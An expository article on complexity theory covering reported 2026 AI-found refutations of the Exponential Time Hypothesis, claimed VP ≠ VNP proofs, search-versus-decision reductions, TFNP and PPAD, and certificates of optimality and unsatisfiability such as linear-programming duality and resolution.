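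In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). By the 2020s, researchers had reduced the time for 3-SAT from 2^n to about 1.307^n, which is 2^(0.386n). If ETH is true, further improvements can't bring the 0.386 down to c. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and hundreds of papers have assumed it to show that the best known algorithm for some problem is close to optimal.

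OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic announced another a few hours later. GeekWeek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two companies' models had reached almost identical proofs on the same day, 16 October. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, which also settles whether there are any, in time

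2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, log log n/√log n approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, which contradicts ETH. But the running time is still far from polynomial, so the result leaves P versus NP open.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise a review, but they do not appear to have published a result by the end of November. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an interview with all three, calls the review independent. However, GeekWeek Interia reports that OpenAI chose Impagliazzo to assess its proof and that academics criticised the company for selecting its own reviewers. Both laboratories released Lean versions. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's version proves a slightly weaker bound than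 the paper, but one that still refutes ETH.

Specialists already describe the result differently. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat ETH as false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes that the algorithms refute ETH "if the reported bounds hold". Molter's wording seems safer until the reviewers report, although two separately announced proofs with machine-checked versions are much stronger evidence than an ordinary preprint.

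If the refutations stand, they also weaken one argument for P ≠ NP, which is that no one has found a counterexample in decades. The same kind of argument had been a large part of the case for ETH. Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH, told his interviewers that he felt vindicated.

### How the algorithm works

The first step turns counting into one large sum. For F, the formula with three variables and six clauses from the first section, we draw a point for each variable and each clause, and a line from each clause to every variable in it, which makes nine points and 18 lines. We then put a bit on each line. A variable's point has weight 1 if all its lines carry the same bit, and 0 otherwise. A clause's point has weight 1 if the bits on its lines make the clause true, and 0 otherwise. We multiply the nine weights together and add up the products over all 2^18 = 262,144 ways of placing the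 bits. A product is 1 if the bits come from an assignment that satisfies F, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 2, one for 011 and one for 101.

A structure like this is called a Boolean tensor network, and working out the sum is called contracting it. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) uses the same kind of translation to count satisfying assignments.

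Adding up all 2^18 products takes far more work than trying eight assignments. A better method merges two points at a time. Each merge removes the bits on the lines between the two points, but the merged point needs a table with an entry for every setting of its remaining lines, and these tables can get very large. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) considers a network of K points in which every pair shares the same number of bits, with S bits in total. If K is large, every fixed order of merging takes about 2^(4S/9) steps or more.

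Anthropic's algorithm gets below this by using many orders at once:

1. It gathers the points of the formula's network into K groups, so that every two groups share a string of bits.
2. It rewrites the tests that the two ends of a line carry the same bit as a sum of terms, some with a minus sign.
3. It merges groups of points separately for each term, in an order that is cheap for that term. The result is a smaller network of the same kind.
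4. It repeats the process on the smaller network and adds up the results with their signs.

In the simplest identity of the type used in step 2, the expression (1 + (−1)^a (−1)^b)/2 equals 1 if the bits a and b are equal and 0 if not. Each of its two terms is a product of a factor that depends only on a and a factor that depends only on b, so the line between them is no longer needed. Applying this identity to one line at a time saves no time, because the number of terms doubles with every line. The algorithm saves time by applying identities to whole sets of lines, chosen so that computing all the terms takes less time than using a single merging order would.

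The square root in the bound comes from the repetition. Each level squares K, the number of points the method can handle, and, in the version Majdoddin analyses, divides the exponent per bit by √2. After j levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^j and the exponent per bit has shrunk by a factor of √(2^j), so the exponent per bit is proportional to 1/√log K. Since K can grow as a fixed power of n, a formula with a bounded number of clauses per variable takes time 2^(O(n/√log n)). Formulas with more clauses must first be split into many sparser ones, which adds the factor log log n.

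### Why an older hypothesis survives

In 1990, nine years before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−e)) for input length L and any constant e above 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement for 3-SAT with the number of variables n in place of L. Refuting SH would require reducing the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99, but the new algorithms only divide n by something that grows more slowly than any power of n. The figures in the table use 1 for the constant hidden by the O, which makes the algorithms look much faster than they are.

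| Variables n | New exponent as a share of n | n^0.99 as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 2^64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 | 0.0008 |
| 2^4096 | 0.19 | 5 × 10^−13 |

Most of the hardness results built on ETH therefore survive in a slightly weaker form. For example, a known reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a planar formula (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) of size about s^2. If some algorithm solved planar formulas with n variables in time 2^(n^0.49), then 3-SAT could be solved in about 2^(s^0.98), which SH rules out. ETH excluded running times up to 2^(c√n) for a small constant c, while SH excludes 2^(n^a) for every a below 1/2. This loss is tiny compared with what some of the first reactions suggested. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov, a specialist in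 such bounds, thought that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination.

The lower bound weakens more where it depended on a logarithm. Suppose points are arranged in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one from each row so that every two chosen points are joined by a line. There are k^k choices. ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better than trying them all, but SH does not rule out one that takes about 2^k steps. For k = 100, k^k is 10^200 and 2^k is about 10^30. Molter points out that the new algorithms are not known to give such an improvement. Stefan Szeider has proposed keeping the old bound for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

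### When the new algorithms would become faster

A bound with an unspecified constant gives no information about any particular formula, so several researchers have worked out how large a formula must be before the published proofs guarantee any gain. Majdoddin, in a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, improves several steps of Anthropic's algorithm and then compares it with the best known alternatives. He also cites calculations by Szeider and by Tulsyan, who compare the algorithm with trying every assignment, and reports that his own model reproduces their figures. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) works out the required formula size for OpenAI's proof.

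| Analysis | Algorithm | Clauses per variable | Size needed for a guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majdoddin | Anthropic's, improved | 1 | about 2^420 clauses |
| Majdoddin (estimate) | Anthropic's, improved | any number | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
| Tulsyan | Anthropic's, as published | 1 | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Szeider | Anthropic's, as published | 5 | 2^275,616 clauses |
| Dias and Lima | OpenAI's | bounded | more than 2^(10^9) variables and clauses |

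Even the smallest of these, 2^420, is about 2.7 × 10^126, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever write down a formula of that size. These figures are limits on what the proofs guarantee, and a better analysis or algorithm could lower them, as Majdoddin's changes did. But he also proves that, under his simplified cost model, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however well its constants are tuned. His paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof needs checking, as do the others. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on that proof, because all four analyses put the crossover far beyond any usable size.

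The gap between finding and checking for the formula with 100 variables is therefore the same as it was before October. Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences. Williams thinks the result could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas, but that would require new algorithms.

### The two claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for polynomials. VP contains the families of polynomials of moderate degree that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute. These circuits combine variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VNP contains the families that can be written as a sum of values of a VP polynomial over all ways of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1, which is much like adding up the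 results of a quick check over all possible certificates.

The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, which look nearly the same. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms. A shortcut from school algebra computes a determinant of this size with fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists.

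Earlier proofs covered only restricted circuits. In 2021, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022), Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas showed that some polynomials are hard for circuits that must alternate between addition and multiplication in a set pattern. Anthropic's new claims are for circuits without that restriction. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, Anthropic's paper claims that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. It claims the same, over every field, for a polynomial with one term for each round trip that visits every point of a graph once. It also claims that both bounds hold even for circuits that only approximate these polynomials.

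The paper is about 70 pages long and names Claude, Anthropic's model, as its only author. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independently written programs accepted its Lean version. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the documentation as saying, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." An expert still has to confirm that the statements in the Lean files match those the paper claims to prove.

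Even if both proofs are correct, they leave P versus NP open, because a lower bound for arithmetic circuits does not automatically apply to programs. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while a program only has to give the right output for inputs of zeros and ones. For example, x^2 and x are different polynomials, but they agree at 0 and 1. A program can also read individual bits and decide what to do next, which an arithmetic circuit cannot do.

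The permanent also involves counting, which can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Suppose a matrix has a row for each of n workers, a column for each of n jobs, and a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. Its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different suitable job. Edmonds's matching algorithm finds one such assignment, or shows that there is none, in polynomial time, so finding one is easy even if counting them is proved hard.

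In 2000 Peter Bürgisser proved that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a somewhat stronger form of P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP for the complex numbers. The converse is not known, so a proof of VP ≠ VNP removes a possible obstacle to P ≠ NP without establishing it. Varun Kanade of Oxford told РБК-Україна, in *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, that the new results may bring a solution closer but that it will probably need new approaches. According to Root.cz, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

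## Turning yes-or-no answers into solutions

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, but most people who have a problem want a solution. For NP-complete problems, a program that answers the yes-or-no question can be used to find a solution with a modest number of calls. We will call such a program a judge and assume for now that it is always right. For other problems, a judge may not help find a solution, and even for satisfiability, its usefulness depends heavily on which question it answers.

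### Four questions about F

Suppose we have a procedure that determines only whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. We can use it to find a satisfying assignment for F, the formula with three variables and six clauses from the first section, by fixing one variable at a time.

| Question | Clauses still to satisfy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is F satisfiable? | all six | yes |
| Is it satisfiable with x1 true? | x2 or x3; not x2 or x3; not x2 or not x3 | yes |
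| With x1 and x2 true? | x3; not x3 | no, so x2 is false |
| With x1 true, x2 false and x3 true? | none | yes |

The resulting assignment is 101 (x1 true, x2 false, x3 true). Each question is another satisfiability question, because making x1 true satisfies every clause that contains x1 and deletes "not x1" from the others. (A clause that becomes too short can repeat a part, as in "x2 or x3 or x3".) After the "no", we don't need to ask whether x2 can be false, since we already know that some solution has x1 true. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, one to learn whether a solution exists and one for each variable. For 100 variables, that is 101 questions, compared with 2^100 possible assignments. Complexity theorists call this property self-reducibility.

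Each question has to build on the earlier answers. If we asked separately whether F has a solution with x1 true, one with x2 true and one with x3 true, the judge would answer yes each time, because the solutions are 101 and 011. Combining the three answers gives 111, which breaks the last clause. In *Are search and decision problems computationally equivalent*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson studied whether a parallel computer could avoid asking the questions one at a time.

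If the number of clauses grows in proportion to n, we ask about n questions that are each about as long as the formula, so writing them down takes time of order n^2. Regan, Sivakumar and a co-author showed that a much faster reduction is unlikely. A reduction that ran in time n times a power of log n would give every problem in NP an algorithm that takes time 2^((log n)^k) for some constant k. This would refute both the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990.

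### Why this works for every NP-complete problem

Let L be any NP-complete problem, let R be its relation, and suppose that we have a judge for L only. Given an instance x whose answer is yes, we can find a y for which R(x, y) holds as follows:

1. Cook's construction turns x into a formula. It leaves the cells for the certificate free, so every satisfying assignment contains a suitable y.
2. We fix the variables of this formula one at a time, as we did with F. Each step asks whether some formula is satisfiable.
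3. Our judge only handles L. But satisfiability is in NP and L is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time program translates each question into an instance of L with the same answer.
4. We read y off the finished assignment.

The formula has polynomially many variables, so the procedure takes polynomial time, not counting the time spent answering the yes-or-no questions. A fast algorithm for the decision problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the search problem. This is why it made little difference that Cook and Karp worked with yes-or-no questions while Levin worked with solutions.

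Particular problems often have a more direct method. The graph we made from F has 18 points and contains a clique of six. With a judge for cliques, we can delete one point at a time, ask whether a clique of six is left, and put the point back if the answer is no. After at most 19 questions, only the six points of one clique remain.

### Judges of complete and partial answers

A much weaker judge checks whether a complete assignment satisfies the formula. It is easy to build, since it just looks up each variable's value and evaluates the formula. But if we can use only its answers, we have to try assignments one at a time, and each "no" rules out just one of the 2^n candidates.

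A decision procedure for satisfiability can also determine whether a partial assignment can be extended to a satisfying one. When k of the n variables are fixed, a "no" rules out 2^(n−k) candidates. With 100 variables, a "no" after fixing only the first eliminates half of all assignments.

This spares the person asking the questions from searching, but the judge has to do the work instead. When no variables are fixed, the judge has to decide satisfiability, and nobody knows how to build a judge that does this quickly for every formula. A fast judge is easy to build for some special cases, such as formulas whose clauses have only two parts.

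A partial answer can break no rule so far and still be impossible to complete, so checking for broken rules can't replace the yes-or-no question. If x1 and x2 are true in F, no clause has failed yet, because the two clauses that could still fail also depend on x3. The check would let us continue, although both 110 and 111 break a clause. Similarly, a half-filled Sudoku grid can have no repeated digits and still have no solution.

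### Checking a chain of reasoning

The same distinction appears in recent work on language models, which often write out a solution as a chain of steps. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows how hard generation can be without a way to judge partial answers. In one construction, a model produces strings of D bits, and a simple parity condition determines which strings are acceptable. The model is one of 2^(D−1) possible models, and a query gives no information about which one unless it exactly matches a hidden prefix. Any method then needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average. In another construction, complete strings can be checked in polynomial time, but generating them as required is NP-hard.

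In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge of partial answers can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a solution. They assume that if all the steps so far are correct, the generator produces a correct next step with probability at least α. The probability that a whole chain of L steps is correct may then be only α^L, which is about one in a million for α = 1/2 and L = 20. If the judge can check only complete chains, we need to generate about a million of them on average to find a correct one. If it can check each step as it is produced, we can discard a bad step and try again, which takes two tries per step on average, or 40 for the whole chain. With up to 11 tries allowed per step, the probability of completing the chain is above 99 per cent.

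Their theorem covers a judge that has to be learned, using an expert who labels steps during training. Let γ be the share of problems on which the generator has the property above. With high probability, training produces a system that meets two conditions on new problems of the same kind:

- it outputs an incorrect chain with probability at most ε_s;
- it outputs "I don't know" with probability at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

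Here δ is the allowed probability that training fails. The terms ε_s and ε_c shrink with more training, and they depend on how often the learning method can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a step. If it never accepts a wrong step, ε_s is zero, but it may make many more mistakes in training. With 1,024 candidate judges, a majority vote among those not yet ruled out makes at most 10 mistakes. A method that must never accept a wrong step can make as many as 1,023, all of them rejections of correct steps.

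The theorem assumes that one of the candidate judges always agrees with the expert and that every correct partial chain can be completed, since otherwise the generator could not have a chance of at least α at every step. Balcan and colleagues point out that the expert therefore has to check for progress as well as for logic. Repeatedly adding lines like "5 = 5" to a proof introduces no logical errors but makes no progress. For a hard search problem, telling a promising step from a dead end can be as hard as the search itself. The theorem bounds the number of training problems and of questions to the expert, but not the computing time needed to tell these steps apart.

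If each training problem comes with a complete list of its correct chains, the expert isn't needed, because a partial chain is correct exactly when a chain on the list starts with it. For F, the list is 011 and 101, so "10" is correct and "11" is incorrect. Somebody must solve the training problems to make these lists, so the method is useful for problems nobody has solved, provided that the learned judge is still accurate on them.

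### When deciding is easy and finding is not

The test of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena answers the yes-or-no question "Does n have a factor other than 1 and n?" in polynomial time. But nobody has published a fast method for finding the factors on an ordinary computer, and much of today's encryption relies on the lack of one. The method used for F worked because fixing a variable of a formula leaves another formula. It fails here because fixing the first digit of a factor does not leave another number to test for primality.

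We could find a factor of n with a different yes-or-no test, one that tells us whether n has a factor between 2 and any k we choose. For example, the smallest factor of 91 above 1 is at most 9, since 10 × 10 is more than 91. We ask about k = 5 (no), then k = 7 (yes), then k = 6 (no), so 7 is a factor. For a 200-digit composite number, about 333 such questions are enough. Pitassi (1995) and her co-authors note that a search problem always reduces to some related decision problem. Factoring therefore shows only that a test can be perfectly accurate and still not help us find a solution, not that finding is harder than every kind of deciding.

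*The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1992) asks whether there are problems for which being able to decide if a certificate exists doesn't help find one, whatever we accept as a certificate. Each choice of what to accept gives a different relation for the same decision problem. To certify that 91 is composite, one can supply a factor or point out that 2^90 leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, since the remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime. One can even supply nothing, because the checker can run the primality test itself. The paper defines search as reducing to decision for a problem if it does so for at least one of the problem's relations. Compositeness is therefore not a counterexample, because the last relation leaves nothing to find.

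They proved that if EE ≠ NEE, some problem in NP fails even this generous test. EE contains the decision problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^(c·2^n) for some constant c. NEE contains those whose yes answers have certificates that an algorithm can check within a time bound of the same form. The assumption resembles P ≠ NP at far longer running times and implies it, but they left open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough.

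One way to prove the result is to construct a problem so sparse that the judge's answers carry almost no information. Take a problem in NEE but not in EE, read each instance as a whole number m, and write the instance as a string of N = 2^m ones. The strings are so long that certificates can be checked in time polynomial in N, so the padded problem is in NP. Suppose a program could find certificates in N^k steps with the judge's help. It could only ask about strings of length up to N^k, and at most k log2 N of those have the right form to get a yes. We could then replace the judge by trying every combination of answers for those strings, at most N^k in all, and checking whether any combination leads to a valid certificate. The padded problem would be in P and the original one in EE, which contradicts the assumption that the original is not in EE.

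This problem is artificial, and it cannot be NP-complete, because search reduces to decision for every NP-complete problem. Bellare and Goldwasser suggested a more natural candidate, deciding whether a number is the remainder when some square is divided by a given divisor. For example, 30 qualifies for the divisor 91 because 11^2 = 121 leaves remainder 30. The number 11 certifies this, but they knew of no general way to produce such evidence using only a procedure that answers the yes-or-no question. Producing any of the known proofs required the ability to factor the divisor.

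### Problems that always have a solution

FNP is the class of relations R(x, y) that a program can check in polynomial time, with y of polynomial length. FP contains the relations whose search problems have polynomial-time algorithms. By the reduction above, every search problem in FNP has such an algorithm exactly when P = NP. TFNP contains the relations in FNP that are total, so every instance x has at least one correct y. One example is finding a prime factor of a whole number above 1. In lecture slides, Robere calls the corresponding decision problems "boring" because the answer is always yes.

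A solution can be hard to find even when it is guaranteed to exist. *Proofs of Existence* (Buss, 2016) includes the theorem that if every problem in TFNP had a polynomial-time algorithm, then every problem in both NP and coNP would be in P. For a problem in both NP and coNP, we can ask for a certificate of either answer, and one of the two must exist. For primality, we would ask for either a nontrivial factor or a Pratt certificate.

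However, theorists don't expect any problem in TFNP to be NP-hard. Suppose that satisfiability reduced to a total search problem. One program would turn a formula into an instance x, and another would turn any solution y of x into either a satisfying assignment or the answer that none exists. Even if the formula were unsatisfiable, x would have a solution y, because every instance of a total problem has one. Anyone could check y and run the second program on it to confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable. So y would be a short certificate of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP. Most theorists doubt that NP equals coNP, so they need evidence other than NP-hardness that total problems are hard.

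According to Christos Papadimitriou's *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (1994), TFNP probably has no complete problems, so theorists classify its problems by the principle that guarantees a solution. In Communications of the ACM's *How hard is it to solve a problem*, Papadimitriou describes following an existence proof step by step, turning the "hard math" steps into polynomial-time algorithms until only a simple combinatorial principle remains.

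For the class PPAD, the principle is that if a finite graph of points joined by arrows has a point where the number of arrows in differs from the number out, it has another such point (Epitropou 2012, *FNP & TFNP*). In the standard problem, End of the Line, each of 2^n points has at most one arrow in and one out, and a short program computes which points a given point's arrows connect it to. We start at a point with an arrow out and none in, and have to find another point where a line starts or stops. Checking a suggested point takes a couple of calls to the program, but following the line from the start can take nearly 2^n steps. PPAD contains the total search problems that reduce to End of the Line.

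The best-known example, from game theory, is finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a pound if the coins match and loses one if they don't. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because the loser would want to switch, but if both toss their coins, neither can gain by doing anything else. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Checking a proposed equilibrium means working out what each option would earn, which takes about 20,000 multiplications for two players with 100 options each. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium up to a small error is PPAD-complete for three or more players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete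 for two. A fast algorithm for finding equilibria would therefore give fast algorithms for End of the Line and every other problem in PPAD.

A problem can lie outside such a class and still be easy. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) considers lists of constraints where every assignment breaks at least a fixed fraction of them. The task is to find a constraint that a given assignment breaks. Picking constraints at random finds one after a few tries on average. Yet the paper proves that, in a model that counts only how many values of the assignment a program reads, some of these problems lie outside two of the largest classes in TFNP, one of which contains PPAD.

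Until recently, the evidence that PPAD is hard on typical instances rested on strong cryptographic assumptions. In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, a November preprint, Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) replace these assumptions with an idealised setting in which every program can look up values of one random function. They prove that a fast program can generate PPAD instances that any solver limited to polynomially many look-ups has at most a negligible chance of solving. For a narrower class called UEoPL, polynomially many look-ups are enough to find a solution, although the computation between them may take very long. They caution that hardness in this setting does not generally carry over to ordinary programs, and it is still open whether a standard cryptographic assumption could replace the random function. They report that ChatGPT 6 found the PPAD proof after they gave it two of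 the paper's other results, and that they then simplified the proof and wrote the paper themselves.

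## Checking that an answer is best, or that no answer exists

A solution proves that one exists, but it is not evidence about candidates nobody has checked. Many useful claims are about every candidate, such as that a route is the shortest or that no input makes a program or trained network fail. Some of these claims have certificates as short as a solution, but others have no known certificate that short, and checking the evidence for them can take longer than solving the problem did.

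### A route under 500 km

Suppose towns A, B, C and D are the corners, in order, of a square with 100 km sides, and straight roads join every pair of towns. A driver has to visit all four and return to the start. The route A–C–B–D–A uses both diagonals, of about 141 km each, and two sides, for a total of 483 km. Adding up the four distances proves that a route under 500 km exists. It doesn't prove that this route is the shortest, and it isn't, because driving around the square takes 400 km.

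Four towns allow only three different round trips, so we could prove that 400 km is the minimum by listing them, but 12 towns allow 19,958,400. A better proof uses a circle with a radius of 50 km around each town. The circles touch but do not overlap. On any route, the driver covers at least 50 km inside each circle on the way to the town and another 50 km on the way out, so every route is at least 4 × 100 = 400 km long. The certificate is the list of four radii. To check it, we confirm that no two radii add up to more than the distance between their towns, which takes six comparisons for four towns and 66 for twelve.

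The bound from circles does not always match the length of the shortest route. If the towns form two distant clusters, the circles leave most of the space between the clusters uncounted. We can then draw a moat around a whole cluster, which every route has to cross at least twice. Even with moats, the bound may stay below the length of the shortest route.

### Where these claims belong

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip, or tour, through a list of cities. If all distances are whole numbers, three claims about it fall into three complexity classes.

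| Claim | Class | What short evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Some tour has length at most k | NP | a tour of that length proves the claim |
| No tour is shorter than k | coNP | a shorter tour refutes the claim |
| The shortest tour has length exactly k | DP | a tour of length k proves half of the claim, and a shorter one refutes it |

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class DP in *The complexity of facets (and some facets of complexity)* (1984). A problem is in DP if the answer is yes exactly when two conditions hold, one in NP and one in coNP. *Complexity of Stability* (2019) gives the simple example of deciding, for a pair of formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. We can solve any instance of a DP problem by putting two questions to the judge from the previous section, which answers yes-or-no questions in NP. To check that the shortest tour has length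 k, we ask whether there is a tour of length at most k and whether there is one of length at most k − 1. The first answer must be yes and the second no.

Besides exact optima, *The Complexity of Domatic Criticality* (2026) lists uniqueness and criticality as sources of such problems. To say that a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment is to say that it has at least one and that it does not have two. A critical formula is unsatisfiable but becomes satisfiable when we remove any one of its clauses.

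Deciding whether a tour within a given length exists is NP-complete. So if every true claim of the form "no tour is shorter than k" had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. However, some optimization problems do have such certificates for every instance.

### Multipliers that prove an optimum

The goal of a linear program is to find the largest value of a sum such as 3x + 2y when x and y must satisfy linear inequalities. Suppose a bakery makes x batches of bread and y batches of cake and earns 3x + 2y. Its oven, sugar and flour impose the limits in the table. The plan (3, 1) satisfies all three limits and earns 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. To prove that no plan earns more, we multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number and add the results.

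| Limit | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ 4 | 2 | 2x + 2y ≤ 8 |
| x + 3y ≤ 6 | 0 | 0 ≤ 0 |
| x ≤ 3 | 1 | x ≤ 3 |
| Sum | | 3x + 2y ≤ 11 |

Every plan that satisfies the limits also satisfies their weighted sum, so 11 is the maximum. The multipliers (2, 0, 1) are the certificate, and a reader can check them without knowing how anyone found them.

Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. If the multipliers are a, b and c, we minimize 4a + 6b + 3c while the weighted sum still covers 3x + 2y. The duality theorem guarantees that whenever a linear program has an optimum, the best multipliers prove a bound equal to it, so a claim that a plan is optimal always has a short certificate. As with primality, mathematicians had the certificates well before a fast algorithm. They knew the duality theorem by about 1950, and Leonid Khachiyan published the first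 polynomial-time method for linear programs in 1979.

Other problems have similar pairs of certificates. Suppose water runs from a reservoir to a town through pipes of known capacity. A plan that carries 5 litres a second proves that this flow is possible. To prove an upper limit, we choose a set of pipes whose removal would cut the town off. All the water must pass through them, so the flow cannot exceed their total capacity. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the largest flow always equals the smallest such total.

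The certificates can also show that no solution exists. If three workers can do only two jobs between them, they cannot each have a different job, so naming those three workers is enough to prove that no solution exists. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that whenever it is impossible to give every worker a different suitable job, there is a group of workers who outnumber the jobs they can do. Edmonds wanted his imaginary supervisor to receive this kind of evidence.

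The guarantee fails when the variables have to be whole numbers. Let a, b and c be 0 or 1, with a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1. At most one of them can be 1, so the maximum of a + b + c is 1. Adding the three inequalities and halving the result gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5. No other multipliers give a smaller bound, because setting all three variables to 1/2 satisfies the inequalities and reaches 1.5. We can still finish the proof by rounding 1.5 down to 1, since a + b + c is a whole number. Integer programming, which is linear programming with whole-number variables, is NP-hard, and its proofs of optimality may need very many rounding steps or separate cases.

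### Refuting a formula in seven steps

The formula F has two satisfying assignments, 101 and 011. Adding the clauses "not x1 or x2 or not x3" and "x1 or not x2 or not x3" excludes both, so the new formula, G, has none. One proof of this is a list of all eight assignments, each with the clause it breaks. For larger formulas, a proof by resolution can be much shorter. Resolution takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, and joins their remaining parts. For example, "x1 or x2 or x3" and "x1 or x2 or not x3" give "x1 or x2", because x3 can make only one of the two clauses true.

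| Step | Clauses used | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 or x2 or x3; x1 or x2 or not x3 | x1 or x2 |
| 2 | x1 or not x2 or x3; x1 or not x2 or not x3 | x1 or not x2 |
| 3 | not x1 or x2 or x3; not x1 or x2 or not x3 | not x1 or x2 |
| 4 | not x1 or not x2 or x3; not x1 or not x2 or not x3 | not x1 or not x2 |
| 5 | steps 1 and 2 | x1 |
| 6 | steps 3 and 4 | not x1 |
| 7 | steps 5 and 6 | the empty clause |

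The empty clause has no parts that could be true, so no assignment satisfies it. Any assignment that satisfied G would also satisfy every clause derived from G, so G has no satisfying assignment. G is also critical, since each assignment breaks exactly one of its eight clauses and becomes a solution when we remove that clause.

Taking seven steps is barely less work than checking eight assignments. But in a formula with 100 variables, the clause "x1 or x2" excludes a quarter of all assignments, and a refutation can reuse it many times. If every clause has at most two parts, resolution produces only clauses with at most two parts. There are 2n^2 such clauses for n variables, apart from the empty clause, so a refutation needs at most about 20,000 clauses for n = 100.

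Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation (Beyersdorff, 2026, *Introduction to Proof Complexity*), but the refutation can be very long.

### How long a refutation has to be

The classic hard example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if no two may share. The corresponding formula has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. For 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses.

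Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution refutations of these formulas. Beyersdorff states the bound as at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. The formula's length grows roughly as n^3, which may be why Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound superpolynomial and credit later authors with exponential ones.

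The claim is easy to prove by counting, and Hall's group of workers is a certificate of the same kind. Cutting planes, a proof method that works with inequalities, can carry out this count. For three pigeons and two holes, let a, b and c be 1 if the first, second and third pigeons, respectively, are in hole 1, and 0 otherwise. No two pigeons may share a hole, so these variables satisfy the three inequalities from the previous example, and rounding gives a + b + c ≤ 1. The same holds for hole 2, so the six variables add up to at most 2. But each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the six variables also add up to at least 3, which is a contradiction. For n holes, cutting planes has a refutation whose length is polynomial in n.

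So the absence of a solution may be easy to prove even when a refutation by one method is long. Extended resolution, which lets resolution introduce new variables as abbreviations, also has short refutations of the pigeonhole formulas. Other formulas are hard for cutting planes, but when Beyersdorff lectured, nobody had found any that are hard for extended resolution.

In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) considered every proof method in which a program can check proofs in polynomial time, no false claim has a proof, and every true claim has one. They proved that some such method has polynomial-length proofs of unsatisfiability for all unsatisfiable formulas if and only if NP = coNP.

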